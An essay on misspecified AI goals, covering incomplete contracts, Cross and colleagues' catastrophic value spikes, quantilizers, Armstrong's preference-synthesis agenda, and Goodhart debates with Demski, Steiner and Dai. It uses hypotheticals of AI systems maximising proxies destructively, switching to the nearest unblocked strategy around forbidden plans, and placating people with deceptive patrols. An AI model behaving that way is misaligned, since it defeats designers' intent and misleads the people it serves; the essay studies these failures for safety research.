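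People can still work under incomplete contracts because law and custom fill in many of the gaps. Suppose you hire someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she knows people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. A rule against disturbing anything would sometimes be wrong too, since the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need.

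Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI will need to predict which actions a community would condemn in a given situation. They consider building in a fixed list of norms as impossible as writing a complete contract. An AI that could make these predictions might protect many things its designer forgot to mention. But communities also condemn people out of prejudice, so the AI could learn to serve those prejudices too.

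### Goals that mention everything

An AI can still go wrong when its goal includes every attribute people care about. Cross and colleagues study goals that increase with each of these attributes but trade them off at the wrong rates. An AI with such a goal always moves toward the efficient frontier, the states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. When the possible states are bounded, some wrong set of trade-offs can lead it to the point on the frontier that people like least. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it could still serve as many meals as possible and leave no one satisfied.

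Giving a value even a small weight can greatly improve the outcome. Suppose beauty in Neth's world can fall to −100 and the AI gives it only 5% as much weight as happiness. The AI stops with beauty just below zero, and the total is about 4.18. If it had ignored beauty, the total would have been about −95.7. If beauty turned out not to matter, the small weight would have reduced happiness by only 0.07 units. This is a good argument for including doubtful values at a low weight, though it depends on diminishing returns. If happiness and beauty always traded one for one, the AI would put everything into happiness, just as if the designer had left beauty out.

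The railway example from the previous section doesn't divide value into attributes. Cross and colleagues instead measure misspecification by the share of states that the AI gets wrong, and a single wrong state was enough to cause a crash. Each additional switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches produce more than a million. A test that allowed one error in a million would therefore be too lenient.

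States that people regard as perfect give some protection, because an AI that agrees about even one of them might choose it. That protection disappears in Cross and colleagues' model of a continuous world, where a state might be the exact positions of a large number of atoms. The test in this model ignores small differences in value and allows larger ones in a small share of states. They prove that however strict the test is, some catastrophic value function can pass it. They start with people's own values and lower the best states slightly, by too little for the test to count. They then add a very narrow spike that gives the worst state the highest value. Random tests would almost never find the spike, but an AI that searched for the highest value would find it. Spikes are especially easy to miss when the world can vary in many ways. A region that covers a tenth of the range in each of ten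 dimensions takes up only one ten-billionth of the space.

Cross and colleagues say that this value function is "not particularly natural" and that, with a strict test, they expect the most natural value functions to be well aligned with people. Some evidence suggests that machine-learning systems tend to learn simple functions, and a spike at exactly the worst state seems an odd thing for them to learn. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, so this doesn't settle how likely training is to produce such a spike.

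They suggest looking at AI designs that don't search for the single best option. One is a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top share of its options, such as the best tenth. If a spike covered one state in a thousand, a quantilizer choosing from the best tenth would land on it about 1% of the time, while a maximiser would always choose it. A quantilizer would be less useful against an omitted value, because the options that score highest may all have the same fault. In Neth's world, for example, every state with more than 4 units of happiness has less than 2 of beauty.

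## Armstrong's proposal to keep quirks and biases

If leaving one thing out can do so much harm, a designer might try to include almost everything. Stuart Armstrong took this approach in a 2019 research agenda, written when he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The agenda describes how an AI could combine one person's preferences, including contradictory ones, into a single utility function. Armstrong explained it on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He gave the agenda about a 10% chance of working as a route to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

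### Building one function from many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that an observer can't infer what someone wants from her behaviour without further assumptions. The agenda's main assumption is that a person's preferences are the judgements she makes in her head when she imagines how things could go. She may lie about these judgements or mistakenly act against them, but when she lies, she usually knows that what she is saying differs from what she thinks.

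Armstrong calls each of these judgements a partial preference, because it covers only a small part of the world. Someone planning a trip to the cinema might imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer going with the friend. Almost nothing else in the universe affects that judgement. The AI would gather a huge number of partial preferences, often by working out how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. It would then group similar ones and extend them to situations the person has never considered.

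Next, the AI has to put the preferences on a common scale. One method Armstrong has used gives the best possible outcome for each preference a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. The AI then multiplies each score by how strongly the person holds that preference, so an overwhelming desire for chocolate counts for more than a mild wish for company at the cinema. It adds up the results if the preferences are about the world. Armstrong expects this to settle most conflicts, since two preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

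*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to representing values as a utility function, partly because some values may have no common scale. Armstrong wants one anyway because he thinks other kinds of preferences tend to drift. For example, someone might swap a chocolate mousse for a cherry pie and then the cherry pie for a maple pie, and what she ended up eating would depend on the order of the offers.

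Armstrong's *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* corrects a fault in plain addition. Suppose each comparison gives half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser. A woman prefers a walk to a film, so the walk has 0.5 and the film has −0.5. She also prefers the film to three other ways of spending the evening, which raises the film's score to 1. The film now scores higher than the walk, even though she prefers the walk, just because the AI asked her more questions about films.

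Armstrong's replacement chooses scores whose gaps match the strengths of all her comparisons as closely as possible, which puts the walk back above the film. If she prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a strength of 1, A scores 4/3 higher than C. This is a compromise between the gap of 2 from adding the first two comparisons and the gap of 1 she reported directly.

### Preferences about what kind of person to be

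Even a correct sum can let a preference fall to nothing. Suppose a woman wants to be generous and also wants to read good books, and the AI can help her more cheaply with reading. Maximising a sum might turn her into a tireless reader who never gives anything away. Armstrong treats wishes about the kind of person one is as identity preferences. He considers them more fragile than preferences about the world, so he combines them with a soft minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. For two scores a and b, one version is

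soft minimum = (a × e^(−a) + b × e^(−b)) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b))

where e is about 2.72. Each extra point makes a score count about 2.72 times less, so the lower score dominates.

| Generosity | Reading | Sum | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 2.01 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.0005 |

An AI that maximised the sum would be indifferent between these four lives, but one that maximised the soft minimum would choose the balanced one. This guards against an AI having a value such as generosity on its list but never acting on it, which a longer list can't prevent. This version of the formula has a small flaw. With generosity fixed at 4, raising reading from 5 to 10 lowers the result from 4.27 to 4.01, so the AI would have a slight reason to keep her from reading more.

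In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong describes the soft minimum as strong diminishing returns to any one preference. He would rather have the AI copy how people trade off their preferences than have the trade-offs decided in advance. His *Full toy model for preference learning* gives an example in which two robots sort objects into bins, and one wants to contribute at least as much as the other. It cares mainly about its own contribution until it catches up, and after that it doesn't mind which robot does the work.

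These rules are all defaults that a person's meta-preferences can change. By default, a wish to be thin gets no priority over a wish to eat cake now. But if a person thinks their long-term wishes should count for more, as many people do, the AI would give those wishes more weight.

### Why Armstrong does not want an elegant answer

Armstrong wants the result to be adequate, meaning that it respects most of what the person cares about and avoids disaster. He doesn't think an ideal result exists. People contradict themselves, philosophers disagree even with themselves about how to resolve the contradictions, and someone may form different preferences if she hears the same information in a different order. A theory on which only pleasure matters is much tidier because it ignores most of what people want. Armstrong thinks the risk of losing valuable preferences far outweighs any gain in simplicity.

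Armstrong also expects that small errors would not make an adequate result unacceptable. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views about future populations, one favouring the greatest total happiness and the other the greatest average happiness. An AI that weighted them 45 to 55 might create a very different world from one that weighted them equally. But if the equal weighting would be acceptable to her, Armstrong thinks the other should be too, provided the AI also includes the rest of her preferences. He thinks the most obvious route to disaster is giving some preferences far too much priority over others.

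Armstrong has no way to include at least one preference that he considers perfectly reasonable. He expects people to reject any utility function an AI presents as theirs, mostly because an AI presented it. Only a function that no such process had produced would satisfy this preference.

Charlie Steiner liked the agenda more than most proposals for value learning, but he thought it had too many hand-designed parts. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he compares the agenda with early work on image recognition, in which researchers spent a long time building in features and reasoning steps that people could understand. Success eventually came from much bigger models with far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features.

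Armstrong replied on the Future of Life Institute podcast that people who build an image classifier can check whether it labels pictures correctly, but nobody has a correct account of a person's values to check against. One of the choices he makes by hand is to use a weak regulariser. A regulariser makes a learning system favour simpler explanations over ones that fit every detail of the data. A strong one would remove quirks, along with any real value that looked like a quirk, and Armstrong argues that a designer could never learn from the data that it should be stronger. This is a good reason to make the choice openly, but a designer also couldn't learn from the data that a weak regulariser had kept too much.

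Steiner's other concern is that the AI might describe people at the wrong level of detail. Someone who wants to stay healthy isn't asking for each organ to be in a particular state. The difference hardly matters with today's medicine, but with better technology she might be glad to become a cyborg, and an AI that had recorded preferences about her organs would try to stop her. Steiner argues that an AI trained only to predict people would move towards these more detailed descriptions. In another discussion, he suggested that such an AI might conclude that he wants to emit carbon dioxide.

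A reader thought Steiner was too confident about this. People's brains also represent the world differently, but a visitor to a foreign country can learn the local values reasonably well. The reader suggested that the AI could find every plausible interpretation of a person's values and ask her about cases where they conflict. Steiner answered that people give contradictory answers about situations far from everyday life. He is probably right about remote futures, but asking would still help with ordinary cases, such as whether someone cares about her organs or only about being well.

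### The price of bread

Armstrong wants to keep quirks and even biases partly because he fears losing a fragile value. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, he also argues that keeping them probably has little downside.

Armstrong compares a quirk to a government rule that caps the price of bread. Suppose a loaf costs $3 and the government caps the price at $2. Bakers can sell loaves two-thirds the size, so each slice costs the same as before. They can also replace the expensive breads with more cake, or something close to cake. People end up with a slightly worse mix of bread and cake than they would have chosen, but they lose much less than if bakers had kept selling the same loaves for $2.

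This works because the government makes one rule and then stops. It could respond to the smaller loaves by regulating their size, then their quality, and then by capping the price of cake or banning it. Each new rule would remove another way of adapting, and the losses would become large.

Armstrong thinks quirks are more like the single rule. An AI would weigh each quirk against everything else the person wants, so a quirk would have less force than a law. Quirks also tend to be less consistent than other preferences, which makes them easier to work around. He points to trolley problems, in which someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Most people hate these choices, but health systems routinely make similar ones. Rules such as the Hippocratic oath keep individual doctors from facing such choices, while large organisations make them through a bureaucracy that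 spares any one person the pain of deciding.

### An AI that respects the fear of terrorism

Armstrong accepts that a few biases, such as the obsession with terrorism, are expensive. But he attributes part of the cost to governments' inefficiency and internal power struggles. An AI that tried to maximise human survival while respecting people's fear of terrorism could do much better.

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend, and that road safety saves one life per $1 million while counterterrorism saves one life per $20 million. If nobody feared terrorism more than other dangers, the government would spend everything on roads and save 100 lives. Because people do fear it more, the government spends $60 million on counterterrorism and $40 million on roads. This saves 43 lives, 57 fewer than if it had spent everything on roads. An AI might discover that $5 million of highly visible patrols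 would make people feel just as safe. Even if the patrols prevented no attacks, the government could spend the other $95 million on roads and save 95 lives, only 5 fewer than without the fear.

Armstrong suggests that the AI could also find ways to soften people's immediate reaction to attacks, which would remove much of the attacks' impact. He compares all this to the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an AI whose designers forbid one plan switches to the most similar plan they didn't forbid. Safety researchers usually see this as a danger, because it makes rules for an AI hard to write. Armstrong wants the AI to treat biases this way, respecting them only as much as it must. A more capable AI has more plans to choose from, so he expects satisfying quirks to require relatively smaller sacrifices as its power grows. For example, if $1 million of patrols could calm people, one life would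 be lost because of the fear.

He calls this reasoning by weak analogy and thinks the issue needs further investigation.

### Getting around values as well

A reader of the post found the bread example worrying, because an AI that could get around biases might also get around real preferences. Armstrong replied that the AI would also satisfy the preferences it got around, and that it should ultimately prevent deaths from terrorism and other causes. The response was that a market pursues short-term profit whatever rules people try to impose on it.

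Armstrong's reply points to a real difference between the AI and the market. A baker doesn't want bread to be cheap, so the price cap is only an obstacle to him. But an AI with the fear of terrorism in its utility function gains both when it relieves that fear and when it saves a life, so it has no reason to look for ways to avoid keeping people alive.

But the AI looks for the easiest way to satisfy a preference as the AI understands it. In the terrorism example, it treats the fear as a wish to feel safe. Some people may instead want fewer attacks, or may think that being murdered is worse than dying in a road accident. Patrols that only look impressive would give them nothing they wanted, and would deceive them too. On the podcast, Armstrong raises a similar question about whether virtual reality would count as being with friends if it could really make someone feel that other people were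 present. An AI that decided it would count might find virtual company easier to provide.

His health system example has the same difficulty. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sacrifice one person for several others would say that the bureaucracy breaks a moral rule without upsetting anyone.

This is a serious problem for keeping doubtful preferences, because the designer keeps them when she can't tell whether they are values or biases. If the AI does as little as it can to satisfy each one, any real values among them may be barely satisfied. If it satisfies all of them generously, the loss from keeping the biases will be larger than Armstrong estimates. The AI can get some guidance from a preference's strength and consistency, since a strong preference that applies in many situations is harder to satisfy with a token gesture. But a real value can also be weak and inconsistent, like the wish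 for a rollercoaster to feel a little dangerous.

Token service to a value may still be better than none. In the earlier case, omitting a real value causes a loss of 100, keeping a false one causes a loss of 1, and the threshold for keeping a doubtful value is about 1%. If the AI preserves only a fifth of the value's worth, keeping it prevents a loss of 20 instead of 100, and the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 5%. She would still keep most doubtful preferences, as long as the false ones really do so little harm.

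### Strong and consistent biases

Some mistakes can keep a person from getting what they want. A comment on *The low cost of human preference incoherence* describes someone who wants something sweet but has a mistaken idea of sweetness and asks for a cucumber. An AI that respected the mistake would give them the cucumber instead of something sweet.

Keeping other biases would cause large losses because they are consistent. A man who is prejudiced against an ethnic group might not want its members living on his street. If the AI finds them homes elsewhere, he objects to their children attending the local school, and then to their shops. His prejudice blocks each way around it, like the government that keeps adding rules about bread, so by Armstrong's analogy the losses would be large.

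A bias can even waste more resources as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose a woman's real values are worth 99 × ln(x) when the AI spends x units of resources on them, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The AI also wrongly believes she has another wish, worth 1 for every unit spent on it. It will spend 99 units on her real values and the rest on the false wish, because after 99 units, another unit spent on her real values would add less than 1. The false wish therefore gets 1 unit if the AI has 100, and 999,901 if it has a million.

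Armstrong's scaling method would help here because it gives the best possible outcome for any preference a score of 1, so each unit of resources spent on the wish would be worth less when more resources were available. A wish with little weight could no longer take over, though one that the AI believed she felt strongly about could still take a large share.

The method has several ways to reduce a bias's weight. It removes or changes preferences that rest on factual errors, so the prejudiced man's objections might disappear if they depended on a false belief about crime. The *Full toy model for preference learning* also lets a meta-preference reduce the weight of any preference whose strength varies with the wording of the question. For example, the weight of a preference whose strength averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 4 would fall to 1. This would remove many inconsistent quirks,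 which would do little harm if kept, but it would barely reduce the weight of a consistent prejudice.

The man might also be ashamed of his prejudice, and the AI would then give it less weight. But in *Toy model #6*, a person's rational preferences override the others only if he puts great weight on his own rationality. Armstrong doesn't want people to change their views every time they fail to find the flaw in an argument. People also can't be ashamed of biases they haven't noticed. A commenter on the full toy model gave the example of surveys, where people have trouble using a consistent scale for things that differ enormously in value. The AI uses judgements of intensity to set its weights, so an error like this could distort many preferences at once.

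Steiner trusts the method less with every step that relies on meta-preferences, because people often recommend ways of resolving their own conflicts that would be disastrous if carried out. Wei Dai similarly worried that many people's meta-preferences are terrible. In one of Armstrong's examples, a sorting robot wants only its preferences that involve the bins to matter, and this single meta-preference erases all its preferences about the conveyor belt. That seems harmless for the robot, but if a person had a similar wish for simpler values, the AI might delete real ones, which is the error Armstrong most wants to avoid.

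The method keeps the man's prejudice if it doesn't depend on a factual error and he is content to have it. Armstrong accepts that a bigoted, selfish or evil person will end up with a utility function that is bigoted, selfish or evil too. He has suggested removing people's wishes to harm others before combining different people's utility functions, but he leaves that step outside the agenda.

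## Serving values that nobody can list

A designer has to think of a doubtful preference before she can decide whether to keep it. She may also be confident that people value other things that she can't name. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives a small mathematical model of this situation. Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once someone tries to maximise it. Armstrong argues that an AI can maximise expected utility and still avoid much of this problem, provided its goal includes what the designer knows about her ignorance.

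### Five known values and a thousand candidates

The model has 1,005 variables, which all start at zero and can't go lower. People certainly care about five of them. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which 100. The AI has a budget of 1,000 units, and investing x units in a variable raises it to √x, so returns diminish. Raising a variable that nobody cares about wastes resources but does no other harm.

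| Policy | Each of the five known values | Each of the 100 unknown values | Average of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund only the five | 14.14 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Fund all 1,005 equally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight each by its probability | 8.16 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Fund the right 105 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.09 |

An AI that considers only the five known values gives each of them 200 units and leaves the other 100 real values at zero. An AI that funds all 1,005 candidates equally brings every real value to about 1, although 900 of the candidates are useless. An AI that knew which 105 were real could bring each of them to 3.09, so funding the 900 useless candidates loses about two thirds of what was achievable.

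On average, equal funding loses 68%, which is a large loss, and omission is only somewhat worse at 78%. The two policies differ greatly only in the last column, where omission scores zero. The model therefore supports a strong preference for inclusion mainly if neglecting a single value can ruin the rest.

The AI can raise the average further by weighting each candidate by its 10% chance of mattering. With square-root returns, the best investment is proportional to the square of that probability, so a known value gets 100 times as much as a candidate. The candidates still reach 0.82, because the first small investment in a variable raises it a lot.

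### Average or minimum

Maximising the expected average works less well when some values need far more investment than others to reach the same level. Armstrong models these as "stiff" variables. He says they need 40 times as much investment, but the behaviour he describes fits variables that yield √x/40 from an investment of x, which need 1,600 times as much. The figures here use 1,600.

Suppose 40 of the candidates are stiff, so that about four of them are real values. An AI maximising the average leaves all 40 at about 0.0005, because its resources do more good elsewhere. The average falls only from 1.17 to 1.15, but about four things people value get almost nothing.

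Armstrong's remedy is to score an outcome by the lowest level among the 105 real values. The AI can't observe this minimum, but it can calculate its expected value. If no variable is stiff, the AI divides its resources equally among all 1,005 candidates. Abandoning one candidate would raise the others by only 0.05% and carry a 10% chance of reducing the minimum to zero.

If one variable is stiff, the AI raises the others to 0.99 and the stiff one to only 0.07, betting on the 90% chance that nobody cares about it. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that nobody cares about any of them is about 1.4%, so the AI brings all the variables to the same level, 0.12. With 99 stiff variables, that level is only 0.08.

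Armstrong considers this cautious behaviour much closer to what people would want. But with 40 stiff variables, the AI uses about 98.5% of its budget on them, even though nobody wants about 36 of the 40. If values simply add up, it achieves only about a ninth of what it could by maximising the average. Armstrong suggests that a soft minimum, like the one he later used for identity preferences, would allow less conservative trade-offs.

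### What makes a needless inclusion cheap

Without diminishing returns, the comparison between the policies reverses. If investing x raised a variable by x, funding only the five would produce 1,000 units of value, while funding everything equally would produce about 104, because over-inclusion would waste nine tenths of the budget. Omitting some of the five would lose no value, as long as the values added together.

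A small change in how fast the model assumes returns diminish would also reverse the result. With returns of √x, or x^0.5, equal funding beats funding the five by a total of about 105 to 71. With returns of x^0.6, funding the five wins by about 120 to 105. A designer would have to know the rate quite precisely before relying on equal funding.

The length of the list also matters. Equal funding does worse than funding the five if the list contains more than 2,100 variables that nobody wants. Weighting by probability never does worse in this model, but its advantage shrinks as the list grows. If the 100 unknown values were among a million candidates, taking them into account would raise the expected average by only about 0.1%, so knowing that some values are missing is of little use to a designer who has no idea where to look for them.

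In a discussion of the post *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019), Wei Dai asked why an AI that never resolved its uncertainty wouldn't waste an astronomical amount on things people might value but don't. Armstrong answered that the loss could be acceptable, because he thinks human values have diminishing returns and maximising the wrong goal would probably be worse.

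Their disagreement depends on how fast returns diminish. If investing x gives √x, equal funding loses 68% of the achievable value whatever the budget. If it gives ln(1 + x), which levels off faster, the loss is 71% with a budget of 1,000, 25% with a million and about 10% with a trillion. Armstrong's answer is good for a very capable AI if people's wants level off this quickly, but Dai's objection stands if some of their real values keep growing with resources.

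### Candidates that do harm

The model also assumes that unwanted variables are harmless. Armstrong doesn't work out what happens if they aren't, so the following arithmetic is an extension of his set-up. Count each wanted variable as 1, and let H be the combined harm weight of the 900 unwanted ones. Raising all 900 by one unit then does as much harm as raising H wanted variables by one unit does good. Equal funding produces a total of

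0.9975 × (105 − H)

while funding only the five still produces 70.7. Equal funding therefore loses once H passes about 34. Spread over 900 variables, that is under 4% as much harm from each as a wanted variable does good. The harm could also come from a single candidate with a weight of 34.

An AI that knew H could do better by giving the candidates less weight. At H = 34, the best such policy has an expected total of about 97, compared with 71 from funding only the five. The advantage disappears at H = 100, when the expected good and harm of raising a random candidate are equal. This matches the rule for doubtful items: a candidate with a 10% chance of being real is worth keeping only if the harm from wrongly keeping it is less than a ninth of the good from rightly keeping it. So diminishing returns limit the loss from wasted resources, but they don't make a harmful inclusion acceptable.

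Pursuing one variable that people want can also damage another. A commenter on the 2018 post gave the example of someone who wants both plentiful energy and a clean environment, when producing more energy could mean strip-mining a forest. Armstrong replied that the shared budget captures some of this, because spending more on one variable leaves less for the others. But the budget doesn't capture the destruction of the forest, because an AI in his model that neglects the forest leaves it as it was. Armstrong also acknowledged that the model doesn't cover changes in people's values or rivals who divert resources for themselves.

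### Missing from the list, or pointing either way

The AI starts with a list of 1,000 candidates, which Armstrong acknowledges is hard to produce. If the list missed one real value, the average would fall by only about 1%, but the minimum across all real values would be zero whatever the AI did. Scoring by the minimum therefore strongly protects only the listed values. The model also describes a mild case, because the missing value stays at zero, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would drive it down.

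In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the goal lacks a key variable. He was therefore studying how an AI could add variables as it gained power and knowledge.

*Defeating Goodhart* proposes partly making up for the lack of a complete list by teaching the AI how incomplete people's lists tend to be. In its example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a flag, and it loses points for every turn it takes. If that is its whole goal, it runs over a baby. If the designer adds a penalty for hitting babies, it avoids the baby but smashes vases that people also valued. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things it shouldn't crush. From a few more labelled examples, it could learn that people value about one object in six, at about a tenth of the value of a baby.

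Suppose a baby is worth 100 points and each turn loses the robot 1 point. Crushing an unfamiliar object then has an expected loss of 10/6, or about 1.7 points, so the robot will take one extra turn to avoid it but not two. But people may actually value one object in three. The designers might start with an estimate of one in twelve, raise it to one in nine and then to one in six, and stop. A robot that noticed this pattern could raise the estimate to one in three by itself, and would then take three extra turns to avoid an object.

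This corrects an error that designers consistently make in the same direction. Dai asked about a different kind of mistake, in which designers are certain that a kind of computation has zero value when it is in fact terrible. He couldn't see how the AI would deduce that they were wrong. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was more an aspiration than a worked-out method.

A designer might also know that a variable matters without knowing whether people want it higher or lower. Suppose an AI can't tell whether a man wants more or less contact with his neighbours, and considers both equally likely. The expected benefit of changing the amount of contact is zero, so the AI acts as if he doesn't care about it. It might then leave him with no contact at all if that helped with another goal. Armstrong mentioned this difficulty in 2018 without solving it.

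His 2021 post contains ideas for a partial solution. If people want a variable v to stay between a and b, the goal can require both v − a and b − v to remain positive. The designer only has to know that the man would hate both extremes of contact, not whether he would like slightly more or slightly less. This is useful for values that have a comfortable middle range, but it would frustrate someone who prefers an extreme, such as a hermit who wants almost no contact.

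### Demski's objection

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2019) questioned whether it is enough for an AI to represent its uncertainty by giving each possible utility function a probability and maximising the weighted average. He had once claimed that this handles at least one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency to overestimate whichever option scores highest, but he changed his mind. He argues that the average is itself only a nearly correct goal, so if maximising one such goal is dangerous, maximising the average may be too. The average might withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect it to remain safe under unlimited optimisation.

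The average also doesn't always give the AI a reason to compromise. Suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples, and it has enough metal to make 100 of either. All paperclips, all staples and any mixture each have an expected score of 50. Demski imagines a hybrid object that counts as both. The AI would make hybrids if it had enough metal for 60 of them, but if it could make only 40, it would do better to gamble on one product.

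The AI may therefore choose a plan that scores 0 on a goal with a probability below one half. Suppose the correct goal has a probability of 40% and several other goals share the remaining 60%. One plan scores 0.5 on every goal, and another scores 0 on the correct goal and 1 on all the others. Weighted by probability, the plans average 0.5 and 0.6, so the AI chooses the second. Demski notes that this is a worst case, because the AI has some reason to consider all these goals plausible, and they should therefore overlap a good deal.

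Armstrong replied that the worst case arises only if value under the correct goal grows roughly in proportion to resources. With diminishing returns, an AI unsure whether to make paperclips or staples would make some of each. If 100 of the right object were worth √100, or 10, making only one kind would have an expected value of 5, while making 50 of each would be worth about 7.1. The AI would protect a fragile value even more strongly. If the second plan destroyed something essential and scored −10 on the correct goal, its average would be −3.4, and the AI would reject it.

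This is a strong reply if the AI knows which losses would be catastrophic. But a steep loss makes even a small probability matter, so a false candidate gets the same protection as a real value if the AI scores its violation as catastrophic. A man might mistakenly believe that cutting down a certain tree would be the worst thing that could happen. If the AI gave his belief a 40% chance of being a real value and scored its violation at −10, it would refuse to cut down the tree for a hospital just as firmly as it refused the second plan.

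Demski didn't want to rely on an assumption about resources. He thought it might be more useful to assume that the remaining candidates agree on a lot, since they all generalise from the same evidence about people. He and Armstrong agreed that adding information about uncertainty can reduce the problem, but left open whether this can eliminate it.

Demski and Armstrong also disagreed over whether the correct goal is among the candidates. Demski doubts that people have a single true utility function, or that an AI could represent it if they did. Armstrong defines a person's utility function as the output of a procedure for constructing it, so the correct goal is among the candidates by definition. This resolves the mathematical difficulty, but the procedure could still produce something the person would reject.

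### When the AI should just maximise its best guess

Sometimes a policy that looks reckless is the best one. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares. It is 50.1% sure that the correct square is the one on the left and 49.9% sure that it is the one on the right. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Even someone who valued only the right-hand square would have accepted the rule of staying on the more likely square before seeing the probabilities, because walking back and forth wastes turns.

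Armstrong argues that the policy seems wrong to us because we know human values differ from the squares in ways we haven't told the robot. One difference is diminishing returns. If the points from a square fall with each visit, even very slowly, the robot should keep returning to both squares, however lopsided the probabilities are. A reader of the post pointed out that the exact rate may be hard to infer, and a candidate whose returns diminish slowly could dominate the average.

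Another difference is that one action can often serve several values. Suppose a new square earns 0.7 if the robot's first guess is right and 0.5 if its second guess is right. The expected score is about 0.6, so the robot should stay there and do fairly well either way. But if a square earned 1.5 on the first guess and lost 0.1 on the second, the expected score would be about 0.7, and the robot would choose that square even though doing so might make things worse.

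Armstrong thinks the most important difficulty is that the ideal goal may have too low a probability or be missing. A learning system that prefers simple explanations tends to give a complicated human value less probability than a simpler substitute. Goals that are easy to satisfy also attract more resources, and it may be easier to increase a number meant to record how well people's lives are going than to improve their lives. He suggests putting all the candidate goals on a common scale, although every known way of doing this introduces small distortions.

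An AI may also learn something from the general fact that proxies fail. An AI that knows only that its proxy differs from the true goal by an unknown amount, with each possible error as likely as its opposite, will maximise the proxy because the errors cancel. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong supposes the AI also knows that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than some default policy would. In his example, a nail factory scores itself by the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. An AI that knew this measure would fail when maximised could rule out about half the possible errors, or more, and would no longer maximise it blindly.

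A commenter objected that the AI could find a different extreme plan that the new information didn't cover. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information is of limited use. A designer who knows that her list is incomplete has a similar problem, because she can tell the AI to be careful but not what to protect.

### Asking, and being wrong about one's uncertainty

Rohin Shah pointed out that Armstrong's robot has no way of learning which square is correct. He argued that an AI that can gather information will almost always do worse if it fixes on its most likely or average goal. A commenter on Demski's post argued similarly that an AI has good reason to ask people before acting whenever a plan is good under some plausible goals and bad under others. In ordinary life, asking first would probably prevent many of the errors in the examples above.

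Demski agreed that the AI would investigate, but not to the point of using a whole galaxy's resources on ever finer details of human preferences. Some of the remaining goals might also be impossible to tell apart with any evidence it could get. The AI would then maximise the average of the remaining goals. The highest-scoring plans might be strange ones, far from anything people had given feedback on, because strange plans far outnumber familiar ones. Plausible goals differ most in how they score such plans, so several wrong goals could outweigh the right one in the average.

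Demski mentioned an alternative to averaging, in which the AI raises each goal's score to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. In the earlier example, the plan that scores 0 on the correct goal would score 0 overall, so the AI would choose the plan that scores 0.5 on everything. Under this rule, the AI would never reduce one goal's score to zero to raise the others. The rule would protect incorrect goals in the same way, so it is attractive only if including them does little harm.

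The AI's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives an example of how accurate beliefs would help. The true values of actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5, but some measurements are much noisier than others, so a very high reading is more likely to come from a noisy measurement than from an excellent action. An AI that knows this prefers actions with moderately high readings and avoids the disappointing results of always picking the highest.

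An AI with mistaken beliefs about the noise would correct the readings wrongly and then search for the action with the best corrected score, which is also a proxy. The team hoped that reasoning about uncertainty would still reduce the damage, but doubted that adding more layers of uncertainty about uncertainty would help. They turned to methods that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers.

Demski likes quantilizers because a designer can let them optimise harder as she becomes more certain of the goal. Similarly, Marklund and colleagues' argument for limiting an AI's capabilities holds however little information a designer supplies about her values.

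### Caution about everything

By 2021 Armstrong had become critical of the minimum as a way of being cautious. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* divides variables into three groups. Some are valuable, and more of them is always better. Some are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and without them the valuable ones are worth nothing. Others, such as suffering, could be disastrous if they went far enough below zero. If the AI knew which variables really belonged in each group, it would maximise

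(sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) for each dangerous variable v)

The last term grows very fast. A dangerous variable at −5 adds a penalty of about 148, and one at −10 adds about 22,000. Because the AI is uncertain which candidates are real, it averages this formula over every possible selection.

Putting a variable in the wrong group can be as bad as forgetting it. If the designer lists conscious minds as merely valuable, the AI may trade them for something else. Armstrong thinks misjudging how many real values each group contains usually does much less damage.

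An AI that maximised the minimum over all the possible selections would not let any possibly necessary variable fail. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion candidates, of which only one is really necessary. The AI would protect all of them, whatever else was lost. If one had already failed, it would sacrifice almost everything valuable for a tiny chance of restoring it, although that candidate almost certainly didn't matter. A rule intended to prevent omissions would therefore lead to extreme over-inclusion.

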